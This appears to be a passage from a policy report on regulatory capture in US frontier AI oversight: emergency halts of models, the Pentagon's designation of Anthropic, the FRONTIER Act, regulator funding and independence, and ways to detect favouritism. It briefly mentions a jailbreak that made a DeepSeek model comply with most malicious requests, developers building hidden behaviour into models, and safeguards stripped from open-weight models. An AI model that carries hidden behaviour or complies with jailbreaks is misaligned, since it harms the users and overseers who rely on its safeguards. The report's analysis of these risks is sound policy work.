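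Quartz (2026) reports that Altman confirmed continuing talks about the government taking an equity stake in OpenAI. If it did, officials who halted a competitor's model would raise the value of the government's stake. Congress should bar any official with authority over such a stake from deciding whether to halt a model.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began earlier and concerned different powers. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026, after talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Herrera and Nolan write that no US business had received this label before. The label stopped defence contractors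 from using the models in their Pentagon work, but it didn't take the models off the public market.

The designation rested on two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. In August a federal court in California held that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Any developer that updates its models has that ability, so the reasoning could apply to Anthropic's competitors too. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

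### Did a competitor cause or profit from these actions?

There is no public evidence that a competitor sought any of the three interventions to gain a commercial advantage. Amazon's role in the Fable case comes closest. Amazon builds its own models and has sold compute to OpenAI under a $38 billion agreement since November 2025. But it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from the shutdown. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every lab's models, and it is unclear whether he expected an order. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

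The other callers are harder to judge. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jassy was "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says*. Axios doesn't name the five or more companies it mentions, so one could have been a direct competitor. A public log of contacts would have shown which companies they were.

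There is little evidence that rival labs profited from the restrictions on Fable and Sol. Fable was offline for less than three weeks. OpenAI announced Sol during that time but couldn't offer it to the public until eight days after Fable returned. Other labs may have won customers from Anthropic, but no published sales figures seem to show this. Nothing suggests that Anthropic asked for the limits on Sol.

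OpenAI gained an opportunity from the Pentagon dispute. Within a day of the president's order to stop using Anthropic's models, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. But Altman said publicly that the government shouldn't label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and there is no sign that OpenAI prompted the designation. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, profiting from a decision isn't capture unless the company worked to bring it about.

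Political targeting explains more of the evidence. Officials who target a company act for their own reasons, such as its views or its refusal to cooperate, rather than to help a competitor. Sacks had called Anthropic "woke", and the California court found retaliation. But Sacks denied that the Fable order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute, and the government had genuine security concerns about Mythos. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (quoted in Nolan).

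Officials can misuse the power to block a model, and competitors can manipulate them into using it. These problems need partly different remedies. A ban on competitors' lobbying wouldn't restrain an official with a grudge, and an honest official could still trust a misleading tip even if political interference were banned. The problems can also reinforce each other, because a competitor has less persuading to do if an official already wants to act. Requiring officials to give written reasons for a block and allowing a quick appeal to a judge would help with both.

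After the shutdown, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a scale for judging how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards is. The proposal scores how much a flaw adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A shared scale would make it harder to issue arbitrary orders, but several of the companies writing it compete with one another and with newcomers that had no part in it. Officials should test the scale on models from companies outside the group before using it to halt any model.

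### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would replace improvised interventions with a defined procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The order could apply to a single use or group of users, so officials could act without shutting down the whole model.

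The procedure has two stages:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and main reasons |
| Technical assessment | Not required | Required if the department has published relevant methods |
| Maximum length | 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |
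| Ordinary court review | None unless a final order follows | Federal district court in Washington, D.C. |

Before a provisional order, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait, but would have to explain why in writing. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

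A developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof, with a standard of "adequate evidence", and would have to hand over all the information behind the order. These are valuable rights, and Anthropic's source says the company got no details of the threat on June 12. But the Secretary would issue the order, could choose the hearing officer and would make the final decision on the appeal.

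Court review would come too late. Even a developer that requested a hearing on the first day might wait 30 days for a decision, and the order could last another week. If the Secretary then let the order lapse, there would be no final order, and no court could review the provisional one on ordinary grounds. The developer could still challenge the law or the Secretary's authority as unconstitutional, but it couldn't challenge the evidence in court. Fable was offline for less than three weeks, so a provisional order could have done the same damage without ever becoming final.

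One reason to keep judges out at first is that a court could suspend an order by mistake and release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Some of the evidence might also be secret. But Congress could leave the order in force while a judge reviewed it. For example, a developer could go to court after seven days, and the judge could lift the order only if the Secretary had no reasonable basis for it, such as when the order rested only on a competitor's phone call.

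A final order is easier to challenge, but a court could overturn it only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Filing a lawsuit wouldn't suspend it. Renewals are unlimited, but each needs a new finding based on current facts. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

The bill doesn't clearly require officials to treat similar models alike, so they could halt one model for an ability that its competitors also sell. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a cyber weapon that "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help is public if several models on the market already provide it. A separate exclusion for public information weakens that argument, because it covers only what people can get from "a source other than a foundation model". Congress should require officials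 to compare the model with others on the market and explain any difference in treatment.

The confidential channel for reporting critical safety incidents would be open to any member of the public, including a competing lab. Critical safety incidents include a stolen model or a loss of control, but probably not a flaw like the one Amazon found. A chief executive with such a complaint might still phone a cabinet secretary, and nothing in the section on emergency orders requires officials to make that call public. The channel's promise of confidentiality may conflict with the developer's right to see the evidence against it. Employees who report their own company need to stay anonymous but competing companies don't, so Congress could protect individuals' names and require companies that file reports to disclose who they are, when they found the flaw and what they might gain, much as drug petitioners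 must.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue at once over any other action taken on that ground. This would be a major improvement on what happened in June, but officials could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason. Lutnick might have said he was controlling foreign access, and the Pentagon could still have said it was choosing its suppliers. The clause also does little for a company that agrees to a request because it is afraid to refuse. Congress could extend the clause to any national security restriction on a model's public release and require officials to publish informal requests after a short delay.

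### Chinese and open-weight models

American developers also compete with Chinese companies, many of which publish their models' parameters for anyone to use. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems and contributed to a fall in AI-related shares, according to Claims Journal. Free models limit what the leading labs can charge, so the labs would profit from a ban on them even if it did not improve safety.

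There is a good security case for some restrictions. In September 2025 CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Customers who use a Chinese company's own app may send their data to servers in China. A developer could also deliberately build hidden behaviour into a model, and testers might not find it.

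Open-weight models pose a further danger, whatever country they come from, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. An emergency order against such a model could stop its developer from distributing more copies, and might also bind an American cloud company that hosted it in cooperation with the developer. It wouldn't affect a criminal's private copy. Testing a model before its weights are published is therefore much more useful than a power to suspend it later.

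Opponents of such restrictions suspect protectionism. In March 2025 OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled and urged the US government to consider restrictions on models produced in China. The company may have been right about the risk, but it was asking the government to keep out a cheaper competitor. A ban would also hurt American startups that build on open-weight models, and a foreign developer would have little support in Congress. Sacks drew the opposite lesson from Kimi K3, blaming America for "tying itself in knots" with ideas such as government approval of models. That argument also suits American labs, which would face fewer rules.

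Officials should respond to the same evidence in the same way wherever a model comes from. If a Chinese model fails a published test of its safeguards, they should apply the test to American models and restrict any that do equally badly. If the concern is data sent to China, they could restrict the developer's app and still let American companies run the model on their own servers. If the concern is hidden behaviour, they could start by keeping the model out of government and critical infrastructure. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2025 proposed this for federal agencies.

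For open-weight models, officials should ask how much danger publication adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. A 2024 Commerce Department report used this approach and recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them. Today's models are far more capable, so that conclusion may no longer hold for all of them. A ban based only on a developer's nationality or a model's openness would remove harmless competitors and leave any dangerous closed American model on sale.

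## How independent the regulator is

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would sign the order that suspends a model. The Secretary also runs a department that promotes American business, and so would have to answer for the lost sales if the suspended model were a leading American product. Somebody has to weigh safety against economic growth, but an agency responsible for both can do so privately. Promotion also has an advantage inside such an agency, because officials can count exports and new factories but not the accidents an inspector prevented.

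### The division of the Atomic Energy Commission

For twenty years, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to promote the industry it regulated. A 1954 law made it responsible for running the weapons programme, promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards, according to *Our History*, a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). By the 1960s, a growing number of critics were calling the AEC's safety rules too weak. By 1974, even supporters of nuclear power wanted to divide the agency, according to the same history. President Ford signed the law splitting it in October 1974, and in January 1975 the NRC took over safety and a separate agency took over energy research (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

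In 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was too preoccupied with licensing plants to make safety its main concern. One of the agency's commissioners thought it was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

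Industry pressure directly delayed at least one safety measure. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered requiring extra instruments to help operators diagnose an accident, but the industry's trade association opposed them, which delayed their introduction. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the control room couldn't display the full range of core temperatures, which added to the operators' confusion.

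The order of the reviews also made it harder for officials to be strict. A company could get a construction permit without a complete design. The full safety review came years later, after the company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars. The Kemeny Commission thought this could make officials reluctant to order major changes. An AI regulator that first examined a model after a billion-dollar training run would face the same pressure.

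Inspection was weak too. Shortly before the Three Mile Island accident, the reactor's principal inspector inspected it by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. Another inspector spent five months trying to interest the NRC in a 1977 incident at an Ohio plant, where operators had shut off emergency cooling water. He finally reached two commissioners a week before the operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake. Not all of this was capture, since offices that didn't share information and commissioners who stayed out of safety policy would have caused trouble in any agency.

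After the accident the NRC put much more emphasis on operator training and emergency planning. The watchdog group POGO still accused it, in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), of letting serious safety problems fester for nearly twenty years. By 2024 Congress had the opposite worry and told the NRC to amend its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. A regulator that only regulates gets the blame for an accident but little credit for a reactor that works, so it can become too slow, which hurts newcomers with unfamiliar designs most.

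Separation didn't protect the NRC from the president either. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson before his term ended.

### The offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties and inspected the rigs. In the Gulf of Mexico it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history. A month later the department's inspector general reported that one of the service's inspectors had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company.

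After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, the Interior Secretary divided offshore oil regulation among three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. When the new safety bureau opened in October 2011, officials who sold leases no longer managed the inspectors. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the bureau was still using policies from before the spill for investigations and enforcement. All three bodies also answered to the same Secretary, who wanted both oil revenue and safe rigs, so part of the conflict remained in the Secretary's office.

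Both cases suggest that a new name and organisation chart achieve little if the old procedures stay in place. Neither shows how many accidents a split prevents, because other reforms came at about the same time. The July FRONTIER Act would put its Under Secretary for AI Security inside the Commerce Department, an arrangement much like Interior's. A separate agency would be better. If Congress prefers Commerce, it could at least require the under secretary to publish any technical finding the Secretary overrules, with secrets removed.

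### Who can threaten the budget

A regulator can lose its independence through its budget even if nobody interferes with its decisions.

| Source of money | Who can threaten it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Congress, and the president through the budget request | A company under investigation lobbies for a cut |
| Fee for each review | Companies that file applications, and Congress when it renews the fees | Officials treat applicants as customers |
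| Levy on the whole industry | The largest payers, if they can leave or negotiate the rate | Officials go easy on the companies that pay most |

FINRA gets its money from the industry it regulates, as did the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator of savings banks. Some banks could choose their regulator, and the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the office in 2007. A Senate investigation found that one bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue. Examiners repeatedly found serious problems in the bank's lending, but their superiors did little about them before the bank failed in 2008. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010. There are only five or six frontier developers, so one company's share of a levy could easily be larger than Washington Mutual's. Congress should therefore fix the levy's rate in law and not let developers choose their regulator.

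Regulatory fees can be unfair to newcomers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the industry, partly by charging applicants about $300 for each hour of review. An unfamiliar design takes more hours, so its developer pays for the time the regulator spends learning about it. In 2024 Congress ordered a lower hourly rate for advanced reactors.

The best evidence on fees comes from drug reviews. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications, and the agency has promised to finish most reviews by a deadline. Congress renews the system every five years, after the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry. Reviews became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs that later proved unsafe.

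The deadlines seem to have done harm, however. In a 2012 study, Daniel Carpenter and several colleagues found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that these drugs were later withdrawn or given severe safety warnings more often than other drugs. Difficult cases may be more likely to take until the deadline, which could explain some of the difference. If the finding is right, the deadlines the industry got in return for its money were a bigger problem than the money itself.

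An AI regulator could collect a levy without making that bargain. It would still need a target date for each review, because indefinite delay could ruin a newcomer, but officials who miss the date should have to explain why in public rather than approve the model. The FDA waives the application fee, now more than $4 million, for a small company's first drug, and new AI developers would need similar relief.

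### Staff who know the industry

A regulator that hires from the labs gets people who know how models fail, but they keep their friendships there and may keep their shares. Without such hires, the regulator may have to believe whatever the labs say. Shares are a particular problem in AI because labs often pay staff partly in stock that is hard to sell. Federal law generally bars officials from decisions that affect their own investments or a company with which they are negotiating a job. An official with Anthropic shares would have to stay out of Anthropic's reviews, and could also profit from a harsh decision about OpenAI.

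Research on the "revolving door", the movement of staff between regulators and industry, gives mixed results. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined private law firms tended to enforce more strictly, apparently because a record of winning tough cases impressed employers. Those based in Washington, however, showed some signs of leniency. At the US patent office, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that examiners granted significantly more patents to companies that later hired them, and that this leniency lowered the quality of the patents.

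The difference may come from where each group was likely to work next. Law firms want lawyers who know how the government builds a case, because they can sell that skill to many clients. The patent examiners were judging companies they might work for. AI testers are in the examiners' position, since the labs whose models they test are also their most obvious next employers. But being strict with one lab could please a competitor that is hiring.

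Strict enforcement can also make officials' knowledge more valuable to industry. David Lucca and colleagues (2014) found that US banking regulators left for private jobs more often when enforcement was intense. If officials notice this, they may come to prefer complicated rules, which burden small companies most.

A cooling-off period would reduce testers' temptation to be lenient only if it covered the tested lab as well as its competitors. That would bar most AI testers from working anywhere in the frontier industry during the period, and few good engineers would take the job unless Congress paid them to wait.

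### CAISI's money and leadership

CAISI can't afford many such engineers. Congress appropriated $10 million for it in fiscal 2026. A government technology fund also lent it $10 million to cover two years, so IFP, a think tank, puts its annual operating budget at about $15 million. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on compute or contractors. IFP thinks CAISI needs $26 million for basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything required of it under the administration's AI plan. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027.

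A shortage of public money makes private funding attractive. IFP backs a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support CAISI's parent institute, for example by funding fellowships. The foundation could bring in badly needed staff, but no lab should pay for a fellow who tests its models. Private companies already help with the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for AI risks in chemistry, through a partnership with the center. Meta had bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Nothing suggests that the test favours Meta's models, but with more money the center could write its own benchmarks.

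CAISI's leadership has been as unstable as its funding. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and replaced him within days. A department official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. If the Post is right, the White House objected specifically to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. A general rule against hiring from the labs would be defensible, but it would have covered Burns's time at OpenAI too.

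The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent institute, has also served as acting director since then.

The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to put three of the center's senior officials under the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials said the arrangement had begun informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center had also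 stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

Supporters of the move argue that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, but Cairncross took part in approving OpenAI's Sol, so testers would report to someone whose decisions their findings might contradict. Dependence on the White House also makes capture by a company easier, because a company that won over two or three presidential advisers could influence the tests as well as the policy.

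The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget about eight times CAISI's appropriation. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's effort as a share of government spending. The money lets the institute check labs' claims, but the government set it up without legal power to demand access to a model. A lab could therefore put pressure on it by refusing to cooperate. The institute also belongs to the department that promotes British technology.

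The EU's AI Office has more legal power because it is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. The EU budget funds it. The act also provides for a panel of experts, independent of AI developers, who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model. But the office must also support European AI, and the Commission negotiates trade with the United States, which gives it a reason to be lenient with American labs. None of the three governments has fully separated promoting AI from enforcing the rules on it.

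### Checks from outside

Courts protect companies from regulators better than they protect the public from lenient regulators. If officials suspend a developer's model, the developer has plainly suffered harm and can usually sue. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court required people challenging the government to show a concrete injury of their own, even though Congress had authorized any citizen to sue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), it presumed that courts can't review an agency's decision not to enforce, unless Congress has given the agency guidelines to follow. Courts are therefore a reasonable defence when incumbents use a captured regulator to exclude rivals, but a poor one when they use it to weaken rules. Congress could improve this by requiring officials to open an investigation whenever an evaluator reports a specified danger.

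Advocates for the public could press for action inside the agency, where the rule about concrete injury doesn't apply. In 1991 the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group a seat at negotiations and the same information and power to prosecute as the regulator. Companies might try to capture the group too, so other groups could compete to replace it. For frontier AI, a few of the group's staff would need security clearances and have to follow the same secrecy rules as evaluators.

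Such groups also need money. California makes utility companies reimburse groups that contribute substantially to a decision by the state's utilities commission. The commission decides which groups qualify, so a group has some reason not to annoy it. A public advocate's office with a fixed share of the AI levy would be more independent.

State attorneys general don't owe their jobs to the president, which makes them useful if the White House protects a favoured company. But voters elect most of them, so some may choose cases for publicity. A lab could also take its complaint about a competitor to the friendliest office. Few states could afford to pay engineers what labs do.

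Government auditors can investigate an agency but can't force it to change. In 1978 the GAO criticised the NRC for having no systematic way to learn from incidents at working plants, and the NRC had not fixed this by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Congress already requires the transportation secretary to answer the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations within 90 days. It could apply the same rule to GAO audits of an AI regulator, in addition to the yearly review of the IVO market in the July bill.

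All these outsiders need to know what the regulator decided and why. Explanations matter most for cases that officials closed without acting, since no company has a reason to complain about those.

### Looking for favouritism among five developers

Review times are the simplest record that could reveal capture, provided officials count the days a file is with them separately from the days it is with the developer. Penalties are harder to interpret, because a developer with no fines may be either careful or well connected. The Government Accountability Office found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sometimes merged continuing violations into one and reduced fines to spare a company financial hardship. An AI regulator should therefore publish the number of violations it found before merging any, and the fine it first proposed.

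Data on who filed complaints would show how many investigations began with a competitor's complaint and whether those investigations led to action more often than others. Records of attempts to enter the market should include both companies that succeeded and those that applied but gave up. These records would still miss companies that the rules discouraged from applying.

The small number of developers makes it hard to prove favouritism from review times. If there are five developers and two have close ties to the regulator, the most suspicious ranking possible is that those two have the shortest reviews. This would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten possible pairs. If there were twenty developers and eight were favoured, the probability of those eight having the shortest reviews by chance would be one in 125,970.

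Checking more indicators raises the risk of a false alarm. If four unrelated measures each have a 10% chance of making the favoured pair look best, at least one will do so 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Repeated rounds of review help less than they seem to, because a lab whose first model was easy to test will probably submit another that is easy to test. If the rounds were independent, the favoured pair would look best three times in a row by chance only one time in a thousand. An honest agency may also review familiar companies faster, as Carpenter showed, and five developers are too few for researchers to separate familiarity from favouritism.

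Individual decisions can provide better evidence. A second team could judge a sample of safety frameworks and proposed penalties with the developers' names removed, and the GAO could compare that team's judgments with the regulator's. An investigator could also ask why, of two similarly severe flaws in different labs' models, only one led to an order. Private records may reveal intentions that the statistics can't. In the boiler case, an executive's memo revealed more about M&M's intentions than its market share could have. Congress should require officials to keep their messages and notes of calls with developers, and give the GAO the right to read them.
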